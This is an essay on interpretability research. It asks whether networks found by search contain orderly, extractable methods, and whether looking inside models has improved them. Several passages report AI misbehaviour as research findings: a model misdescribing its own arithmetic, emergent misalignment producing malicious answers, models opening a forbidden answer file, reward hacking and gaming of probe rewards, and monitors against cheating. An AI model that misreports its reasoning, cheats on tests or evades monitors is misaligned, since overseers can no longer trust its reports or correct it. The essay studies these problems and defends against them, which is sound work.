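When a person or an AI agent runs a search, the result is a system that scores well. Asking whether that system contains understanding combines two questions. One is whether it follows an orderly method inside or uses a pile of tricks that happen to give the right answers. The other is whether people can work out what the method is. A system could be perfectly orderly and still be too hard for anyone to figure out, as the smartphones would have been for Newton. Before trusting a system, Flint would want it to have an orderly method that people can extract.

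A description of how a system works can fit everything people have seen and still be wrong, so it should also predict what the system does with inputs, or under conditions, that nobody used in writing the description. It should also correctly predict the effects of changing parts of the system. If a particular part carries a particular quantity, changing that part should change the behaviour in the expected way, and equally large changes elsewhere shouldn't.

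Intervention matters because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that reads some quantity from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that quantity, just as a listener can judge a car's speed from its engine noise even though muffling the engine wouldn't slow the car.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

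In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a computer to evolve a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change, and limited the search to a corner of 100 cells. Setting up that corner takes 1,800 bits, so there are about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

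The computer started with 50 random settings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played both tones and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It kept the best setting, bred 49 new ones from the better settings with about three random changes each, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. That took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

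Many people had thought the task impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasted about 100,000. Yet the final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a small delay, but fixing another, whose output was not connected to anything, badly disrupted the circuit. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

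The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. The chip had stayed between about 26°C and 36°C during the search, and at 43°C or 23.5°C the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the best circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored a perfect score.

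An engineer who read the wiring diagram and treated the cells as ordinary logic gates would have wrongly predicted that changing the "unconnected" cells would not affect the circuit. The score measured only how well a circuit told the tones apart on one chip at roughly one temperature, so it did not penalize circuits that relied on that chip's quirks. Thompson suggested testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures.

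Researchers later explained much more of the circuit, though most accounts leave this out. They found that it goes quiet within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of each pulse and stays quiet until the pulse ends. Within 200 nanoseconds after that, the output somehow reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this, and the researchers' best guess was a slow change in electric charge somewhere on the chip.

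However, they worked out in detail how the rest of the circuit turns this tiny effect into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along signal paths whose delays are critical. They also found that the circuit returns to a fixed state in every cycle, so it is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of use. An engineer could use that fact without knowing how the timing works. People can therefore understand part of a method, including the part they need, while its core remains unexplained.

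### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have had much more success with a network that does arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock does the same with 12, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first, and took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right as well.

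They then worked through its weights and found trigonometry. With 12 numbers instead of 113, the method would add 10 and 3 like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. This gives 300° for 10 and 90° for 3. Store each angle as its cosine and sine, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. Combine them with the formulas for the sum of two angles:
 cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.87
 sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.5
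 These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c). The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this by doing the calculation on five circles at once, where the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places, depending on the circle. The right answer gets the maximum score on all five. If the circles count equally, its total is 5, and the total for the next number up is about −2.

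Nanda and colleagues tested this description by changing the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with values from a formula, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. These results would be hard to explain if the network were doing something else.

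With this description, the researchers could also see progress that didn't show up in the test score. They measured how well the task could be done using only the five frequencies, and found that the method developed gradually from about the 1,400th pass, thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped. But they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

So gradient descent can find an orderly method, and people can extract it. But the network was tiny and had one task, and the mathematics was familiar. Even with these advantages, the analysis took a lot of manual work.

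### The same answers by another route

Similar networks don't always use that method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. A network with ordinary attention used the trigonometric method, which they call the Clock, while one with its attention held constant used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

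The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07). This lies on a line through the centre at 15°, half the angle of the answer, 1. Every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 6 and 7, has its midpoint on the same line, so the network only has to identify the line.

This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, so its direction is clear, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 away. Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre itself, which has no direction, so the method gives no answer. A Pizza network should therefore give answers with lower confidence when the numbers are far apart on the circle.

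Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network answered correctly 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

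Both networks place the numbers on circles. A researcher who knew the earlier result and stopped after finding the circles would have misunderstood the second network. Even the 75% fit might have seemed good enough if nobody had thought of an alternative formula.

How different the two methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. If so, knowledge of this algorithm could carry over from one network to another, even though the details of the wiring don't.

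### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' movements has discovered the law behind them. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

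Kepler could predict orbits well too, but Newton's law of gravitation explained them and applied to much else. The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the model some extra training on examples of this force, then used a program to look for a formula that fitted its new predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

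That comparison seems somewhat unfair. The model's training data contained positions but no masses, and a planet's own mass barely affects its path. A planet also makes its sun wobble slightly, but Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.5% of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and the positions were accurate only to about 1.4% of that distance. So the model had little chance of working out the planet's mass, which the formula needs. The missing masses can't be the whole explanation, because the model's force predictions were also poor within our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the extra training included 1% of the true forces.

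The result also doesn't show that the model was disorderly inside. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so each moved in an ellipse, and a model that fit ellipses well would have scored well without any notion of force. Such a model could still have been orderly, as Kepler's laws are. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, calls the reason for the failure unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. Brooks would say this moved the ingenuity somewhere else.

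They ran a more general test on Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to sequences that led to the same position. A Transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.708. Training on games improved the scores of four other kinds of network, but none scored above 0.7.

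About 90% of the moves these networks ranked highest were legal, so they must have kept track of something. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. The networks apparently tracked enough of the board to choose a legal move, which was all their original training rewarded. Thompson's circuit likewise worked only across the range of conditions its score required.

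### Two ways to draw a skull

Even if search tends to produce a mess, some kinds of search may not. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Gradient descent trained the others to draw the same pictures.

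The bred networks were much better organised internally. Changing one weight could open the skull's mouth, for example, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, in which what should be one piece of knowledge is split into disconnected pieces and behaviours that should be independent affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two networks can behave the same on ordinary data and still respond differently to intervention.

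This seems to support Flint's fear that search produces tangled systems, but search also produced the tidy networks. The visitors who bred the pictures didn't have to understand the weights. They weren't aiming for a skull, and its ancestors were quite different pictures. Parts that can change separately may help a network remain useful through many changes of direction, but a network trained to copy one picture doesn't need them.

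For the same reason, the comparison may be weak evidence about large language models, which train on an enormous variety of text. Nanda's network is also a counterexample to the claim that search makes a mess, because gradient descent gave it a tidy method. Its training included weight decay, which gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise. So the kind of search seems to matter a great deal.

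### What language models do with numbers and unspoken words

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that computes its last digit, which is 5 whenever a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. For example, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

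A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the method. The tracing has limits too. It follows activity through a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for thoughts that a model could put into words but hasn't. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the chance of the model producing each word, immediately or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts. They could then use these averages to turn the activity at any point into a list of words.

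In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

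Gurnee and colleagues also checked how much of the readable information the model was using. For 90 prompts, they identified the activity associated with each unspoken concept by a method that didn't use the lens, then split that activity into the part the lens could express and the rest. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the lens part fixed. So for these questions, most of what an ordinary probe would have picked up had little effect on the answer by itself.

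The model didn't always use even the part that the lens shows. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model while it read Spanish passages. It then answered "the franc" when asked for the currency before the euro, but still continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. The word "Spanish" was in the lens both times. Anthropic reports that Claude "still interacted normally" when these representations were blocked, but lost its more advanced abilities. A description of how a model handles one task can therefore be wrong for another, even when both tasks depend on the same fact.

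This is evidence of some order inside a large commercial model, and it held up under a good deal of intervention. But the swaps failed in 30–46% of the original tests. When the researchers used the same swap for many different questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent, it worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Numbers were especially hard to swap. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, usually a word or part of one. The study comes from the company that makes the models.

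Some outsiders have looked at the study. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's website, reproduces a small example on an open model, but neither work is a full replication.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

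AlphaZero taught itself chess as well as Go, so any understanding it has of chess didn't come from human games. According to work cited by Nanda and colleagues, it learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented human opening theory by about 60,000.

In a later study, researchers, several of them at DeepMind, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They searched its internal activity for patterns that affected its choice of moves, and kept those that were rare in human play and that another network could learn from examples. Then they showed four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these patterns, along with the moves AlphaZero preferred. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind.

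The grandmasters learned without anyone giving them a full explanation in words. If the improvement is real, people can learn something useful from a system found by search even when nobody can write it down as a formula. But with only four players, it's hard to rule out that practice on unusual positions would have helped just as much. A better study would teach some players the patterns and show others equally difficult positions chosen at random. Even a clear success would show only that players can learn something from the examples, which might differ from what AlphaZero uses.

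### What would settle it

Success on a task can't settle whether a system has an orderly method. Nanda's network answered its training pairs perfectly both when it had only memorised them and after it had learned trigonometry. A high score on new inputs is better evidence because it rules out plain memorising, but the Clock and Pizza methods both achieve one, and the orbit model did so without Newton's law.

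To establish that a system uses a particular method, researchers should write down that method and its most plausible rivals, then find inputs or interventions for which they would give different results. They should predict the results, including the system's mistakes, before running the test. The Pizza method passed a test of this kind because it explained why some pairs of numbers are harder than others. Researchers should also report how much of the system's behaviour the description covers, because a description that is correct for a few well-chosen prompts may not explain the rest.

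Researchers could test whether people have extracted the method by giving one group the description and another group the same number of hours with examples of the system's behaviour. Both groups would then predict what the system does with new inputs and what happens when somebody changes one of its parts. If the group with the description does no better, the description may still be true, but it hasn't given them much understanding.

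It is much harder to show that a system has no orderly method than to show that it has one. The unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit looked like a complete mystery in 1996, but a few years later researchers could explain what they did. When people look inside a network and find no order, there may be none, or they may not yet have thought of the right description.

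## Whether looking inside models has helped to build better ones

Olah's deliberate design is worthwhile only if looking inside models leads to improvements that trial and error wouldn't have found as cheaply. Researchers usually report what they saw and how much the change helped, but rarely how much trial and error would have helped for the same money, so we have to estimate that.

### Filters that were too coarse

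In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked inside a copy of AlexNet, which had won the main image recognition contest the year before. AlexNet's first layer slides filters 11 pixels wide across the picture, four pixels at a time. By tracing strong responses back to the pixels that caused them, Zeiler and Fergus saw that this layer mostly picked up very coarse or very fine patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false pattern that a striped shirt can produce on television when the camera samples the stripes too sparsely.

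In "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2013), Zeiler and Fergus visualized the features learned by AlexNet, an image classifier, and found problems in its first two layers. They cut the first-layer filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and the step between filter positions from four pixels to two. The share of pictures for which the right label wasn't among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

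A plain search could have found this too. Five filter widths and four step sizes make 20 combinations, and one training run took about 12 days on a graphics chip. If, for illustration, four of the 20 were about as good as the chosen one, random search would have taken 4.2 runs on average to find one, or about 50 days. So looking inside probably saved a month or so of chip time, a useful but modest gain in 2013.

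GoogLeNet and ResNet, two of the best-known image networks of the next few years, kept the change and also began with 7-pixel filters and a step of two. Vision Transformers later cut pictures into separate blocks 16 pixels wide, which is much coarser than AlexNet's step, and did very well given enough data, so the fault Zeiler and Fergus saw was specific to one kind of network.

### Checkerboards

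In 2019, Olah's best candidate for a success was his work with Augustus Odena and Vincent Dumoulin on checkerboard patterns, which they explained in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016).

Networks that generate images usually start with a small grid and enlarge it, commonly by adding a patch to the larger image for every point in the smaller one. If the patches are three pixels wide and their centres are two pixels apart, neighbouring patches overlap on every second pixel, so pixels along a row alternate between one contribution and two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, and pixels receive one, two or four contributions in a checkerboard pattern. The overlap is even only when the patch width is a multiple of the spacing between centres.

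Their remedy was to enlarge the grid by copying pixels and then apply an ordinary convolution. This removed most of the pattern, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion still enlarge their grids this way.

Odena and colleagues found the same pattern in the output of an untrained network with random weights, so the operation itself caused it. Someone could have worked this out with pencil and paper. The reasoning is good, but it counts as method understanding rather than learning from a trained model, so Olah's best example gives little support for reading trained weights.

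Trial and error could have removed the pattern with one lucky swap of one enlarging operation for another. But somebody had to care about the pattern, which is easy to see but may barely affect a benchmark score.

### A test borrowed from induction heads

The H3 architecture is a better example because its designers used a fact about trained Transformers to improve a different kind of network.

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Byrne" and the word "Ada" appears again later. An earlier head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Byrne" carries the mark "Ada". The induction head finds that mark and makes "Byrne" a more likely next word.

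Attention compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues suspected that these models lacked the skill that induction heads provide. They gave small models two toy tasks. In one, the model had to repeat whatever symbol had followed a marker. In the other, it read pairs such as "a 2, c 4" and had to answer "2" when it saw "a" again. Models with attention solved both tasks, while existing state space models did poorly.

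They then designed a layer that could do it:

q ⊙ D(S(k) ⊙ v)

Here q, k and v are three versions of the input, S shifts the sequence by one step, D keeps a long-lasting record, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The inner multiplication links each word to the one before it and stores the pair, and the outer multiplication retrieves the pair when the first word appears again. With 125 million weights, the new model came within 0.4 points of a Transformer's perplexity. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 points.

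Dao's later design, Mamba, was partly based on H3, and several companies now sell language models that mix such layers with attention. *Zoology*, a 2023 study, traced 82% of the gap between attention and a related family of designs to this kind of recall. It also found that the earlier toy tasks were too easy, because each required recalling only one item.

Trial and error might also have found H3, since researchers had been testing networks on looking up pairs since at least 2016, without knowing about induction heads. Looking inside models gave researchers a reason to think that this task, out of hundreds of possible ones, mattered for language. That was useful because a toy task takes only minutes to run. Of the three historical cases, this one comes closest to what Olah hoped for, although Fu and colleagues still had to test their layer to find out whether it worked.

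### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, wants to go further and control what a model learns while it trains. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Like Olah, he thinks labs now improve models mostly by trial and error. His plan, which he calls "intentional design", would break each training update into labelled parts and keep only the ones developers want.

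The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where z is the activity, each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each a is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the a's are zero. To see how an update would affect concept j, Goodfire multiplies aⱼ at each word by the overlap between dⱼ and the gradient, then averages over the text.

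McGrath's example is a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. The breakdown shows both effects, along with others nobody asked for, such as more encouraging language and more phrases that begin with "So". A trainer could then let the model learn the arithmetic but not the pirate voice.

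McGrath admits this is a toy problem with other solutions. Trainers could write the same sums without the pirate, or show the model pairs of answers and reward the plain one. He argues that intentional design needs no extra data and can work on each example separately. But he reports no measured improvement for the pirate example, and says current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

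### Fewer false claims

Goodfire's first measured result is about hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on a model's internal activity to provide the score for further training. Unlike the pirate example, this method doesn't split updates into parts.

They worked with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, and asked it for long answers on subjects such as law and medicine. Their system works like this:

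1. One probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. If it looks false, the system asks the model to keep, withdraw or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and training rewards the model for high scores.

The scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so only a change in the text can affect the score. If they read the model being trained, that model could increase its reward by changing its internal activity while its text stayed false. The probes still worked on the trained model after training. When the system used either model's activity to choose among 32 attempts, it resolved about 55% of the false claims it had caught.

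The headline result, a 58% reduction in false claims, has three parts. The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8 without any help, a fall of 10%. When the system inserted corrections into the text as the model wrote, the number fell to 9.6, a further 35 percentage points, apparently because a model writes more accurately just after correcting itself. The corrections themselves removed a net two or so false claims per answer, which accounts for the remaining 13 points.

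The baselines help show what the training added. This table gives the reduction in false claims when the model attempts each correction once.

| Model | Corrections inserted during writing | Corrections kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma with the probes | 31% | 6% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on labelled corrections | 39% | 10% |
| Gemma trained on probe rewards | 57% | 31% |

(The 6% and 57% are calculated from Prasad and colleagues' published counts.) More than half of the headline effect therefore appears without any training on probe rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning also did clearly worse than the new method, but Prasad and colleagues evaluated it on only one run, and more work on that baseline might have improved it. AdamW's history is a reason to be careful about this comparison.

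The best evidence for looking inside models comes from a different comparison. Prasad and colleagues took 256 attempts at each correction from the untrained model and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades. The probes' choices resolved about 34% of the false claims that the system had caught, compared with about 22% for choices based on Gemma's grades. So Gemma's internal activity contains information about truth that the model doesn't reliably put into its answers. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades had made the model hallucinate more.

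The probes were also cheap to run. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a strong outside model that searches the web. These figures exclude the cost of training the probes, which first learned from the same outside model's checks of about five million claims.

Training also made the model more likely to withdraw true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. The original model kept about 37% of these claims, and the trained model kept almost none. This is unsurprising, since the training did not reward keeping a claim. There was about one false alarm per answer. The 58% figure already accounts for these, but users might mind the withdrawal of a true statement more than the average suggests. About 3% of answers also broke down after a bad correction.

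This may have involved little understanding. Prasad and colleagues know that the activity predicts falsehood and can use that, but they say the mechanisms behind the changes in the model remain elusive. A probe is a measuring instrument that a search can use as its score, so the result fits the middle position better than it fits Shah's picture of assembling known parts.

### Steering during training

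Two methods from 2025 use internal directions more directly. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. For each trait, they took a model's average activity when it showed the trait and subtracted the average when it didn't.

Preventative steering adds this direction to the model's activity while it trains on data that would otherwise teach the trait. For example, if the model starts at a trait level of 0 and fitting the data requires a level of 1, the steering can supply the difference. There is then no error to correct, so the gradient does not change the weights in that direction. When the trainers remove the steering, the level returns to about 0. In models with 7 and 8 billion weights, this kept the traits low and preserved general knowledge better than training normally and subtracting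 the direction afterwards.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted directions inside a model during training. Helena Casademunt and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found candidate directions inside the model, read examples to judge what each one meant, and removed those that seemed related to the malice. The model gave about a tenth as many malicious answers as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and it still learned the coding task. But in tests by Runjin Chen's team, ablation prevented malice and flattery but did little to reduce hallucination.

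There are easier ways to fix emergent misalignment once somebody has noticed it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Ablation has the advantage of not requiring examples of the right behaviour, but somebody must recognise the wrong concept inside the model.

### How a blocked concept comes back

McGrath warns against the obvious version of his idea, which is to delete the direction for an unwanted trait from every update. If the training data favor talking like a pirate, the model eventually learns another way to represent pirate talk, even if the trainer keeps deleting the original pirate direction. He calls the alternative "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients.

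In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper from November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained an image network to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training pictures had a land background and every water bird had a water background, so the network could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%, close to chance.

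They then added a penalty on the network's use of the background:

total loss = error + λ × (average of (∇s · v)²)

where s is the network's score for a type of bird, v is the direction for the background, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product ∇s · v is how much the score would change if the background signal got slightly stronger. Several versions of this penalty raised the worst accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

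But when they kept v fixed, the background information gradually moved to a different direction, where the penalty didn't apply. Recalculating v at least every 100 steps largely solved this. When Fel and colleagues applied a standard concept-erasure method to a middle layer, a simple probe could barely detect the background there, but a more flexible probe still detected it almost perfectly. Two layers later, the simple probe could detect it again.

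For example, one group of pictures might sit at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same average, so no simple probe, which adds up weighted coordinates, can separate them. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every picture in the first group and −1 for every picture in the second.

The bird result should also be compared with a method that uses the same pictures but doesn't look inside the network. To find v, Fel and colleagues used 64 birds pasted onto both backgrounds, so the background in these pictures doesn't predict the type of bird. The same pictures could be used to train the network to give the same answer for both versions of each bird. That might work just as well, and it would certainly be simpler.

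Other attempts to use internal signals as rewards have failed outright. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, but when they used the probe in the reward, the model's performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found that some features in a robot's control network were associated with success in a small pilot. It was easy to pick actions that scored higher on those features, but doing so didn't make the robot succeed more often.

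*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a co-author of the ablation method, suggests why this sometimes works. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. The block has to be very strong if getting around it is the only way to do well on the task. But if the model can also do well by learning what the trainers want, the block only has to make the unwanted behavior harder to learn than the wanted behavior. This explains the pirate case, since the data do reward pirate talk. It's less clear that trainers can tell in advance which situation they are in.

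### Simpler tools

Intentional design needs good labels for the parts of an update. In McGrath's example those labels come from sparse autoencoders, which have disappointed some of their own developers. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had trained detectors for harmful requests and tested them on kinds of request they hadn't seen, including attempts to trick the model. A simple probe on the model's raw activity did almost perfectly. Detectors that could use only features from a sparse autoencoder did worse, especially on the new kinds of request. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

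One likely reason is that the sum of dictionary items only approximates the activity, so a probe on the raw activity can use information that a detector limited to the dictionary misses. AxBench, a comparison from the same year, reported worse results. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at steering models towards a concept, and asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that worked on the model's internals.

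Using a simple probe is also a way of looking inside a model, so these results don't show that looking inside is useless. But a probe finds only what somebody already knows to look for and has labelled examples of, while a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody listed. Fel and colleagues used one in this way to identify misleading clues in chest X-rays. McGrath's focus has also shifted somewhat. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he emphasised newer methods that study the geometric shapes concepts form inside a model.

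Prompts can also compete with preventative steering. In inoculation prompting, which two teams described in late 2025, trainers add a request for the bad trait to the training examples and leave it out after training. This one-sentence request plays the same role as the direction added in preventative steering. Fel and colleagues cite work suggesting that both methods succeed because the request or direction already accounts for the unwanted trait, so the model is less likely to learn it.

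*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to control what a model learns without interpreting its activity or weights. A monitor checks the model's output for signs of cheating. When it finds some, the training update changes only a separate set of weights, which the trainers later delete. In the experiments, this also removed cheating that the monitor had missed, though they used only small models and simple monitors.

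### Who has checked the results

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a strong interest in showing that they improve models. Booth reports in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and discloses that its investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME.

His article describes the most striking result in the November paper. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers that they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. A penalty based on a probe for cheating cut this to nearly zero. When the models then moved on to chess problems, which the penalty hadn't covered, the one trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and the one trained with it less than 1%. But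 the models were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. In a case like this, a trainer could also record when a model opens the file and take away the reward. The probe would be worth using where cheating leaves no such record.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the work "could be a breakthrough". She added that its practical use depends partly on whether the improvement justifies the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns. Nobody has published a comparison of the improvement with the effort required.

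No independent team seems to have replicated this work yet. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) comes closest, but it used a different way of summarising a coding model's internal activity. Training guided by these summaries reduced cheating and produced more honest solutions than unguided training. This supports the general idea, but a comparison with unguided training can't show whether a simpler kind of guidance would have worked as well. Goodfire has published code for the November paper, so another team could repeat the bird experiment and add the missing comparison with a network trained directly on the 64 pairs.

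## What follows for funding interpretability research

Looking inside models has so far brought mostly modest improvements, so a funder who only wanted better models might do as well to buy more chips. But philanthropists who fund interpretability mostly want AI to be safer, and a method that improves models partly worries them because it may also speed up AI development.

### Olah's bet on acceleration

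In evhub's account, Olah agreed that his research would probably speed up AI, but bet that the good would outweigh the harm. He thought the main question was whether designing models with the help of interpretability can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search. If it can, AI advances faster, but researchers also start building systems they understand, which he expected to help a great deal with safety. If it can't, interpretability neither speeds up AI nor changes how people build it, but researchers can still use it for auditing, which means inspecting a trained model for problems before anyone relies on it.

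Write A for the value of auditing, q for the chance that such design becomes competitive, D for the safety gain if it does, and C for the harm from faster progress. The value of the research is then

A + q(D − C).

Here are two funders who agree about auditing and disagree about the rest. (The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units.)

| | Hopeful funder | Worried funder |
|---|---|---|
| A, value of auditing | 4 | 4 |
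| D, safety gain from design | 30 | 10 |
| C, harm from acceleration | 20 | 30 |
| Total if q = 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Total if q = 0.5 | 9 | −6 |

The hopeful funder should pay for the research whatever q is, but the worried funder should pay only if q is below 0.2. Someone who worries about acceleration but, like Sutton, expects search to keep driving progress can therefore support interpretability research. They would have to oppose it if they became convinced that deliberate design will work.

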